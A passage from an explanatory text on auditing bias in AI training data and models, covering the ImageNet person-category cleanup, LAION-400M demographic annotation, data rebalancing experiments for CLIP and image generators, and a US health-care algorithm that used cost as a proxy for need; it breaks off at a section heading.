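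The labels were attracting public attention at the time. *Excavating AI* describes, for example, a photograph of a young man drinking beer that is labelled "alcoholic" in ImageNet. Crawford and Paglen, who wrote it, also ran ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed visitors how a model trained on these categories would label their photos. Yang and colleagues had started their audit in 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, so they were not simply reacting to the publicity.

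A harmless word can still be a bad label for a picture, so Yang and colleagues next tested the 1,239 safe categories for imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics of how easily a word brings an image to mind. Crowd workers rated each category from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the researchers recommended keeping only those that averaged at least 4. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "cashier" 4.20, while "job candidate" scored 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

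| Categories of people | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Safe and imageable | 158 | 133,697 |

Only 5.6% of the categories remained. Few would have remained even if the students had been less cautious about sensitive words. In an earlier round of ratings that included the sensitive categories, Yang and colleagues found that only 219 of 2,394 scored above 4.

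An auditor wants to know whether a stranger could tell from a picture that a label fits the person in it, and imageability measures this imperfectly. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, presumably because raters could picture a daughter they knew, though nothing about a woman's appearance shows that she is one. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

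Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy could identify the categories that were not imageable. They trained a classifier on 143 safe categories, and it correctly labelled 63.8% of test images from the imageable categories and 53.0% from the rest. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was only 0.23. The classifier scored 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed old artefacts with distinctive colours and no people. An output audit that looked only for low accuracy would not have flagged this category.

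### Who appears in the remaining classes

The third stage dealt with demographic groups. American anti-discrimination law protects many attributes, but Yang and colleagues considered only three of them visible in a photograph: skin colour, gender and age. They took 100 random images from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least 100. Crowd workers labelled the people who fitted the category by gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age (under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, or over 65). At least two workers had to agree on each label. The team did not use a face detector to find the people because it might have missed some groups.

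These are judgements of how people look, which may differ from how they identify. The labels also apply to the whole image, so a picture of two people can be labelled both "male" and "female".

Women were under-represented overall, though some classes were mostly female. On average, 6.2% of a class's images had the skin-colour label "dark". Judging whether this is too low requires a reference population, which Yang and colleagues don't specify. The average also doesn't show how unevenly dark-skinned people were distributed across classes. They made up 66.4% of "rapper" and 34.5% of "basketball player". This is association bias, and adding images of dark-skinned rappers would strengthen it while raising the overall share of dark-skinned people.

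Another outlier was "first lady", at 51.9%, because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama. Counting images can make a group look well represented even when most of the images show one person. The figures for single classes are also rough. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval around 34.5% runs from about 25% to 44%.

### The proposed rebalancing tool

Yang and colleagues decided against publishing the demographic labels, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. They also doubted that collecting more images would help, since the new ones would come from the same biased search engines. They designed a web tool that would keep the labels hidden. A user would choose a class, an attribute and a target mix, such as equal numbers of women and men or the census figures for an occupation. The tool would then remove images from the over-represented groups until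 the class matched the target.

Suppose a class has 1,000 images, of which 700 show light skin, 240 medium and 60 dark. To protect privacy, the tool always withholds 10% of the smallest group, so that a user can't conclude that every missing image came from a larger one. It would therefore keep 54 images of each skin colour, or 162 in total. Balancing gender at the same time would discard many more. If 15 of the 60 images of dark skin showed women, and this was the smallest of the six combinations of gender and skin colour, the tool could keep only 13 images of each, or 78 in total. For this reason, the tool was to balance one attribute at a time. Even then, it needed at least 10 images in each requested group. Yang and colleagues estimated that it could equalise gender in 131 of the 139 classes, skin colour in 117 and the three adult age bands in 81.

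The tool can't balance religion, disability or anything else the workers didn't label, and it can't change how the remaining pictures show people. The "mother" class consists mainly of women holding children, and rebalancing it by skin colour wouldn't change that. Because the labels are hidden, outside researchers also can't use them to measure a model's error rate for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their portraits.

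### What changed in the public dataset

ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 categories of people from the full dataset. The true number seems to be 2,674, which is the total from the audit's two filters. It is also the difference between the 21,841 categories in the original and the 19,167 in the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Just over a million images were removed with the categories. The 1,000 competition categories stayed the same, but the team released a version of them with blurred faces. The notice doesn't mention the rebalancing tool, and the project page of Yang and colleagues doesn't link to it, so it was probably never released.

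Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined what was left. They found 25,593 images from the deleted categories still in the dataset, because many images had more than one label. Some from "lover", for example, remained under "bosom". They also report that "rapper" contains only Black men. This is compatible with the audit's 66.4% if workers marked the lighter-skinned men as "medium". In that case, the skin-colour count understated how stereotyped the class was.

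Few developers switched to the cleaned dataset. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 published models trained on the large versions of ImageNet. Only one used the cleaned dataset, although 20 were built after its release. Another 62 used the 2011 version or copies of it made at Google and Microsoft, which still contained the deleted categories.

Luccioni and Crawford also object to the whole approach, arguing that assigning someone an identity from a photograph is wrong in itself and that filtering the list of identities doesn't help. The objection is persuasive for "daughter" or "stranger", which name relationships that a photograph can't show, but weaker for "skier", which describes a visible activity. Yang and colleagues partly share this view, suggesting that "basketball player" might be better recorded as a person interacting with a basketball. They also state that even a safe label may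 not be one that anybody can or should infer from a picture.

### The arithmetic of rebalancing

Developers often rebalance a dataset by equalising only the classes, because they already have class labels but rarely have group labels. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that this can unbalance the groups.

In their example, a quarter of the data has the label Y = 1. An attribute Z is present in all of those examples and in a third of the rest. To make this concrete, let Y = 1 mean "nurse" and let Z mean that the person is a woman, in a set of 120 photographs. A developer who wants as many nurses as non-nurses throws out 60 of the non-nurses at random:

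| | Nurses | Others | Women in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30, all women | 90, including 30 women | 60 of 120 (1/2) |
| After | 30, all women | 30, including 10 women | 40 of 60 (2/3) |

The women's share was exactly half and is now two thirds. (One line of the paper prints the new share as a third, but its full calculation puts it one sixth above a half, which is two thirds.) In general, after balancing Y to half and half:

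new share of Z = old share of Z + (½ − Pr(Y = 1)) × (Pr(Z = 1 | Y = 1) − Pr(Z = 1 | Y = 0))

Here that gives ½ + ¼ × ⅔ = ⅔. The same shift could have helped if women had initially made up a third of the data.

A widely used set of American census records from 1994 shows the effect in the other direction. About 24% of the people have high incomes, and women are 14% of the high earners and 40% of the others. Balancing the two income classes would cut the share of women from 34% to 27%. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, tried four ways of balancing the classes in this data. The resulting models found 70–74% of the high earners, up from 42%, but the absolute equal opportunity difference grew from 0.24 to between 0.34 and 0.37. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend balancing class and group together and removing labels that look biased.

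Joint balancing aims to make the label and the attribute statistically independent. Each example gets the weight

Pr(Y) × Pr(Z) ÷ Pr(Y, Z)

where Pr(Y, Z) is the share of the data with that combination of label and attribute. The nurse data above can't be balanced this way, because it has no male nurses to give extra weight to. But suppose that the 30 nurses were 24 women and 6 men, and the 90 others were 36 women and 54 men. Each male nurse would count 2.5 times and each female nurse 0.625 times. The weighted totals would then be 15 women and 15 men among the nurses, and 45 of each among the others. ImageNet's tool would have produced the same independence for one attribute, by deleting images, if a user had chosen the same target mix in every class.

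### When joint balancing works

Schrouff and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a model that recognises animals. Polar bears usually appear on snow, so the model may learn to detect snow. An image can contain signals of the animal alone (its shape), of the background alone (snow or grass), and of both together, such as fur whose colour depends on where the animal lives.

They prove that joint balancing is enough if two conditions hold in the original data. First, among images with the same label, the label's own signals must not vary with the attribute. For example, a bear must have the same shape on snow and on grass. Second, among images with the same attribute, everything else in the picture must be unrelated to the label and its signals. The best model for the balanced data then does not use the background, and it performs equally well however often bears and snow occur together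 in future images.

Experiments with handwritten digits illustrate this. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and each image had a strip of red or blue noise across the top. In the original data the colour nearly gave away the answer. The tests used images in which it no longer did:

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour tied to the label, no balancing | 71.7% | 38.0% |
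| The same, jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced for colour, but a second mark also tied to the label | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, but the colour depends on both label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that if ImageNet is balanced by gender alone, skin colour and age may still vary with the class, and the model can use those. The problem in the last row is harder to anticipate. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are nurses and half are women, that being a nurse is unrelated to gender, and that people have tied-back hair exactly when they are nurses, women or both. Two-thirds of the people with tied-back hair are nurses, and nobody without it is. A model that sees only the hair will give everyone with tied-back hair a score of 2/3 and everyone else 0. All the women get 2/3, while the men average 1/3, even though the data was perfectly balanced.

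Joint balancing can also reduce accuracy when the input causes the label, as when readers rate a review as helpful because of what it says. Schrouff and colleagues then recommend leaving the data unbalanced and penalizing the model during training for using the attribute. The penalty also helped with the mixed signal in the last row of the table. With the second mark, however, it reduced accuracy for the worst-served group to the level of guessing.

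A developer therefore needs to know why balancing failed before trying something else. Schrouff and colleagues tried to diagnose this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which about half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair. Joint balancing raised a hair-colour classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%. Training the model on ImageNet first, to give it a better internal representation, raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but did not clearly close the gap. Applying the penalty to the original data lowered worst-group accuracy to 14.6%. These results resembled those for the digits with a second mark, so the researchers suspect that some other attribute, possibly an unlabelled one, was still correlated with hair colour.

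## LAION-400M: tracing bias from web images to the models trained on them

The much larger datasets behind image generators have no list of categories like the one ImageNet's auditors worked through. LAION-400M, the web collection that Shirali and Hardt used to rebuild parts of ImageNet, contains about 400 million images paired with their alt text, the short description a web page includes for people who can't see the picture. Its makers took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, kept those in which text and image seemed to match, and removed duplicates. A model trained on such pairs learns from whatever words people wrote, so almost any word can serve as a class. An auditor who wants to know how often women appear in images whose alt text includes "engineer" must first find out who is in the pictures.

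Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this for the whole dataset and then tested whether models trained on it, or on similar data, had the same skews. LAION distributes web addresses, not images, and pages disappear over time, so the copy they audited, downloaded in September 2022, has 375.7 million pairs, about 91% of the original.

### Labelling 200 million people

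Girrbach and colleagues first used a detection program called YOLO11 to find the people in the images. It drew about 277 million boxes (267 million according to the paper's appendix). They let it accept doubtful detections because they could discard false alarms later but couldn't recover missed people. One annotator checked 200 images and found 82.5% correct. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the program missed somebody.

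Yang and colleagues had avoided detectors for fear that they would miss people from some groups, so Girrbach and colleagues tested their own detector on two datasets with known demographics. It did slightly better on men and White people in one dataset, and on women and darker-skinned people in the other, which suggests no consistent bias. The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

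To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues showed three million boxes to three AI models that can answer questions about pictures. Each model labelled each box "female", "male", "mixed" (people of both genders in the box) or "unclear". The researchers picked 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, with a looser rule for the scarce "mixed" ones, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which labelled the rest of the dataset. The classifier scored 97.2% on examples held back from training, but this overstates how well it works, because those examples were mostly easier boxes on which the three models agreed. They agreed on only about 73% of the three million. On two other datasets with human labels, the classifier scored 95% and 90%.

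The race labels came from a similar procedure with seven categories, but a candidate image also needed a caption that named a country or used a term related to the category. All three models then had to assign the image to that category. They did so for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" and only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier was therefore trained on images typical enough of their category for all three models to agree. It scored 87.3% on held-out examples.

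Finally, two people labelled 648 of the images themselves. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and was 0.654 between the two humans. If all eight possible answers (seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, p_e would be 12.5%, and these kappas would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of images.

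So the classifier is about as good as a second human opinion. A better classifier would have no more reliable labels to match, because people disagree on roughly three images in ten. This is only a limited problem for tracing bias into a model, since the model is also trained on how people look, not how they identify. But it does affect which findings an auditor should trust. A threefold difference between groups can hold up despite this much disagreement, while a 13% difference may not. Most of the confusion was among White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and between East and Southeast Asian people, so the figures for the smaller groups are the least reliable.

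Similar kappas also don't rule out a systematic mistake. The training pictures for "Middle Eastern" included some whose captions named Iraq or Syria, and many news photographs from those countries show war. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier relied on uniforms or weapons in the same way, it would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence.

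### Low shares and skewed pairings

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. More than half have no visible cue to race. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. The true White share may be higher because the classifier tended to mark White people as "unclear", although there are hints that it did this to Black people too.

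Whether 28% is too much depends on the reference population, and there is no obvious one for a collection of mostly English captions from the whole web. The dataset is clearly skewed relative to the world's population. Captions naming the United States and captions naming India each come with about 600,000 pictures of people, though India has roughly four times as many inhabitants. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix in CC12M, a separate web dataset, so LAION-400M is probably not unusual.

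They then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share:

Δ = (share of images with crime words ÷ usual share) − 1

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

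A rise of 206% means that the share roughly triples, so a group that made up 2% of the labelled images would make up about 6% of those with crime words. But the captions don't show who is accused of a crime. A man pictured beside the word "robber" could be an actor or a police officer, and the list of crime words includes "battery", which also matches captions about things with batteries.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give definitions that keep a low share apart from a skewed pairing. Let π be the target share of a group and y a topic or occupation:

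representation bias = the largest gap, over all groups, between π and the group's actual share

association bias = the largest gap, over all groups and topics, between Pr(y | in the group) and Pr(y | not in the group)

If the target is half men and half women, a dataset that is 80% men has a representation bias of 0.3. If "nurse" appears with 4% of the women and 1% of the men, that pairing contributes a gap of 0.03 to the second measure.

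A group can have a large share of the boxes and still have a bad pairing. Men in LAION-400M have more than their share of boxes, but their pairing with crime is worse than women's. Middle Eastern people have a small share and a bad pairing. More images from the same sources would raise that share without improving the pairing, as with ImageNet's rappers.

Which group has the worse captions depends on the measure. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those with men were negative, compared with 21% of those with women. But a hate-speech classifier gave higher scores to the captions with women. Many of the high scores came from sexual content, and the classifier's developers had built it to detect hatred of women and immigrants in particular.

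To find associations that nobody had listed in advance, Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe every person in the dataset. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits text into recurring patterns, to link the descriptions to about 2,400 topics. Middle Eastern men were linked to weapons and the military, and Southeast Asian people to markets and food. White women were linked to pregnancy and flowers, topics that have little to do with any particular culture, which fits the idea that White people are the default in the dataset. A person needs to review the results, because the method also linked Southeast Asians to the programming language Java, which shares its name with the island, and Black women to volcanic eruptions for no apparent reason.

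### Comparing the data with the models

The tests used two kinds of model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. CLIP models score how well a text fits an image. They turn both into lists of numbers, called internal representations, and training moves the representations of matching pairs closer together. Stable Diffusion generates images from written prompts.

For the data, Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each word c, they counted the matching images that show only women, n_F, and only men, n_M:

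dataset ratio of c = n_F / (n_F + n_M)

For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to women's images − mean similarity of c to men's images) ÷ standard deviation of the similarity over all the images

For each word, they gave Stable Diffusion a prompt like "A picture of a sailor" and collected up to 100 images that each clearly showed one man or one woman. The model's score for the word was the share of those images that showed women.

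The dataset ratio and the CLIP score had a correlation of 0.84 on pictures from LAION-400M, and of 0.75 and 0.80 on pictures from two other collections. Both versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of about 0.80 with the data. Squaring a correlation gives R², the share of the variance that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.80 gives an R² of 0.64. The paper's headline claim, that the data linearly predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models, comes from squaring the correlations in this way.

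### What "60–70% predicted" means

The headline figure of 60–70% is an R², which measures how well the data predicts which words lean more towards women than others. It doesn't measure how far the words lean overall, so it isn't the share of the bias that comes from the data. Suppose women are 30%, 50% and 70% of the pictures for three occupations in the data, and 10%, 30% and 50% of a generator's pictures. The straight-line fit is perfect and R² is 1, yet the generator's share of women is 20 percentage points too low for every occupation. Something similar happens in Stable Diffusion, which draws mostly men for many words that appear mostly with pictures of women in the data.

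An R² of 0.64 also leaves more uncertainty about any single word than readers might expect. The typical prediction error is still √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 times the error from guessing the average for every word. Girrbach and colleagues found only a weak correlation for 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, although nearly all the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and CLIP.

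The correlation also doesn't prove that the data caused the bias. The Stable Diffusion versions in the test were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger related dataset, but their biases matched those in LAION-400M about as closely as CLIP's did. So a dataset can predict the biases of a model that wasn't trained on it, provided the model's own training data has similar biases. It is still plausible that the training data caused the bias, because these models have few other sources from which to learn to associate sailors with men. Proving this would require changing the data and retraining the models.

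Comparing a model's output with its training data can also mislead. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender skews in its training data considerably. Most of the exaggeration disappeared once they accounted for the fact that training captions often mention gender, while their prompts didn't.

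*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which women made up 25% of the training data but only about 10% of the pictures generated for the prompt "engineer". Differences in captions could produce a gap like this. In a made-up example, suppose the data contained 100 pictures of engineers, 25 of them women, and that 17 of the women's captions used a phrase like "female engineer" while none of the men's mentioned gender. The plain "engineer" captions would then cover 8 women and 75 men, and a model that copied them exactly would draw about 10% women. A model can therefore appear to amplify a bias while copying its data faithfully.

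More flexible curves explained little of the variation that the straight line misses, raising R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links are a more promising explanation: a word that rarely appears with women may often appear with other words that do. Random error in the counts must also account for some of the unexplained variation, since a ratio based on 100 images has a standard error of up to 5 points.

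Repeating the test for race gave an inconclusive result because too few words appeared often enough with people who aren't White. If a group makes up 3% of the labelled people, a word with 100 pictures of labelled people will have about three from that group, and one extra picture changes that count by a third. The under-representation the audit found therefore also prevented it from establishing whether racial bias passes from the data to the model.

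### Balancing the data and training again

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the experiment that a correlation can't replace. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image–text pairs from a Google dataset called WebLI, with and without balancing. Their algorithm gives each pair a weight q, the chance of keeping it, so that two averages over the dataset come out close to zero:

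average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair involves the group and 0 if it doesn't, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition sets the group's overall share, and the second sets the same share within each occupation. This extends the joint balancing described for ImageNet to many overlapping attributes. The balancing kept about 90% of the data.

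Some models were trained on a stricter version of the data, which also removed the correlation between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. Balancing "pilot" alone could still leave a model linking pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines, and pictures of machines elsewhere in the data often include men.

Balancing the data affected the two kinds of bias differently. To test representation bias, the researchers had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for ImageNet photographs. Few of these contain people, so a fair model should have no preference. Balancing reduced the preference, and the stricter version often reduced it further. The data used last had the most effect, even when it made up only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. The stricter version made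 it worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on balanced data can therefore correct its default gender with little training, but most of the links between gender and occupations will remain.

In a larger test, they trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion examples from a cleaner part of WebLI. The model saw one photograph of a man and one of a woman, and had to pick the one that showed, for example, a nurse. The figures are the gap between how often it picked the man and the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

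| Source of the photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model picked one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing reduced the gaps by between 12% and 28%. These figures measure the worst occupation, whereas Girrbach and colleagues' R² measures variation over thousands of words, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that balancing removes much less of the bias than "60–70% predicted" might imply. Some of the remaining bias may come from errors in the automatically inferred gender and occupation labels, and some from indirect links like the one between cockpits and machines.

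Balancing did little harm to model quality. In the earlier experiments, it improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images to captions, mainly because it removed pictures of people. With the cleaner data and the newer model, balancing slightly improved both. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing "impactful but insufficient" and recommend doing it from the start of training, together with other corrections.

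Newer methods have brought modest gains. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that adding training examples with the genders swapped cut the gender gap by 6%, and that a variant using a third of the data cut it by 3%. The image side was more biased in CLIP, but the text side was more biased in another model, PaliGemma 2, so the same correction may not suit both. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures with equal numbers of women and men. Its accuracy still differed by gender, and the difference followed how often each gender appeared in a given setting.

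Developers also filter their data before training, often with a program that scores how attractive a picture is. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) describes an audit by Taylor and colleagues of the scorer that helped select Stable Diffusion's training images. At a common cut-off, the scorer kept a disproportionate share of images whose captions mention women and discarded more of those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The images an auditor counts may therefore differ from those used to train the model.

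Audits of these scorers also have problems. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and recorded how the scores changed. On computer-generated faces, the scorer seemed to rate darker skin much higher. On 210 real faces, the same scorer rated lighter skin higher, but by a far smaller margin. Mostly, it gave lower scores after any change to the original photograph.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them. Giving women the same share of the training data doesn't achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

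### Auditing generators from their pictures

Most current image generators have no public training set, so outsiders can examine only their output. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. Each prompt named an occupation, a place or a surname for which the US census records the racial mix, and none mentioned race. American courts have long accepted such proxies as evidence of discrimination in hiring, housing and voting. The audit used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, with 100 images per prompt, all in the style of an ID photograph.

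Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the faces by apparent race. Its kappa with two human raters averaged 0.715, compared with 0.786 between the raters. Agreement was much lower for Hispanic faces, at 0.463, and Gemini applied that label to many faces that the humans considered White. Mucher and colleagues then compared the images with the census using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all racial categories, of |share in the images − share in the census|

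A total variation distance (TVD) of 0.31 means that 31 of every 100 images would need to show a person of a different race for the racial mix to match the census. Flux averaged 0.310, Imagen 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 0.452. All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen produced 172 images classified as Black out of roughly 15,000, and its share of Black people was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%.

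A generator's distance from the census figures doesn't capture every difference in how it depicts people. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, but it had the widest range of skin tones, and the people it drew as Black had much darker skin on average than those drawn by the other two generators. In all three, the images classified as Black resembled each other more than those of other groups did, a form of stereotyping that counting faces would not detect.

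*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with gender. When asked for a man and a woman in the same job, the generators drew both, but they showed the man working and the woman posing for the camera. An existing method for making generators fairer did not change this. This is also association bias, between gender and activity.

Pooling results from several systems can hide even an extreme skew. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Google's image generator produced overwhelmingly images of women and OpenAI's produced overwhelmingly images of men, but the pooled figure of 61.5% women across 3,200 images suggests only a moderate imbalance.

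Newer versions of a model are not necessarily less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found that 76.4% of the images showed men. The widely used SDXL was more skewed than both an earlier and a later version.

A developer can also improve the audit result without changing the model. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues call this a band-aid because it made the pictures more varied but left the model biased. The change may be a real improvement for someone who only uses the finished product, and an output audit would record it as one. But the audit would not show that the bias could return when another company uses the same model without the added words.

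### Actual or aspirational shares

The result of the census comparison depends on which population the auditors choose. Stable Diffusion drew many more Asian people than the US census would predict, but Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix is closer to that of the world. It had the worst score, but could have had the best if the auditors had chosen a different population. The choice matters for gender too. Earlier studies had found generators more skewed than the American workforce, but *BAFIS* (2026) compared generators with German labour statistics and did not find them more skewed.

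It is also unclear whether a generator should match any real population. About 5% of American lawyers are Black. A generator that matches this figure is accurate, but it also repeats the results of past exclusion in every classroom that uses it. Mucher and colleagues describe an imaginary pupil who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times and gets a white man each time. If 5% of the pictures showed a Black lawyer, that pupil would still have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of seeing none in six tries.

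The alternative is an aspirational share, such as equal numbers from every group. It would make the pupil's experience much less likely, but somebody has to choose the target, with no statistic to check it against. It would also mislead a user who wants to know what the profession looks like today. There is also a legal obstacle in the United States, where Mucher and colleagues warn that courts could treat a government requirement to meet demographic targets as forcing companies to express a message. Their method therefore reports the distance from the census and leaves the target to whoever buys the system, such as a school district.

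That seems sensible for an audit, since buyers with different aims can use the same measurements. But it leaves the choice of target to the buyer. A generator always draws some mix of people, and a buyer who sets no target gets whatever mix the training data and the developer's adjustments happened to produce.

### What developers disclose about their data

An output audit can measure how far a generator's images differ from census figures, but it can't show whether the generator reproduces the imbalances in its training data or exaggerates them. That requires the training data, which has become harder to get. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION images that anyone could look up. Users can download Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux Schnell, but not their training images. Google hasn't released WebLI either, so outsiders can't repeat the balancing experiments on the same data.

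Openness has drawbacks for those who publish datasets. Díaz, Dev and colleagues note in *SoUnD Framework* that LAION-5B went out of use after an audit found child sexual abuse material in it. Nobody could have found this material in a secret dataset, which may give other developers a reason to keep theirs secret.

According to Díaz and colleagues, Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from, its main characteristics and their methods for detecting biases in it. This documentation is for regulators, who can request it. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, but a summary of sources won't show how often women appear beside the word "engineer".

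Díaz and colleagues organise a data audit around who is in the data, what is in it, and how the two go together. From the dataset, Girrbach and colleagues' transfer test needed only two numbers per word: the count of images with only women and the count with only men. Developers could publish a table of these counts, made after filtering, without releasing any images. Outsiders could then run the same comparison on a closed model, though they would have to trust the developer's labels.

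## A US health-care algorithm: a well-represented group and a biased label

The number of people from each group in a dataset can look right while the label is wrong, as happened with a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Hospitals and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

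### The scores and the records

The scores helped decide who entered "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use an algorithm to predict need. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, their own doctor received a summary of their records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

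Obermeyer and colleagues studied all primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts passed some of the financial risk to the hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as white. Many patients had scores for more than one year, so the sample contained 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. For each patient-year, the researchers had the algorithm's score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, the costs that followed, and diagnoses and test results from the hospital's records.

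They tested calibration, which means that people with the same score should have the same average outcome whatever their group. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

The result depends on which outcome Y represents. The algorithm passed when Y was cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

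Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers estimate would mean a 30% difference in mortality.

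### How an accurate prediction understated need

The bias arose in four steps:

1. The developer needed a label for each patient's future health needs. No dataset has such a column, so it used the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurance claims record well.
2. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Among patients with the same specific conditions, it was $1,144.
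3. The model learned to predict costs from the previous year's diagnoses, procedures, medications and spending. It had no column for race, but a history of receiving little care can itself predict low spending.
4. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

Suppose a Black patient has four conditions that cost $6,000 each to treat, and a white patient has three that cost $8,000 each. Both will cost $24,000, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score. In general, if H is the number of conditions and k the spending per condition, equal costs mean that k_B × H_B = k_W × H_W, and therefore

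H_B / H_W = k_W / k_B

On this simplified account, spending 21% less per condition on Black patients would produce the 26.3% gap at the 97th percentile. Real costs don't rise in exact proportion to the number of conditions.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including poor transport, job and child-care demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The pattern also appears in a national survey. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that in the survey's highest-spending group, Black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker.

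### What the usual checks would have found

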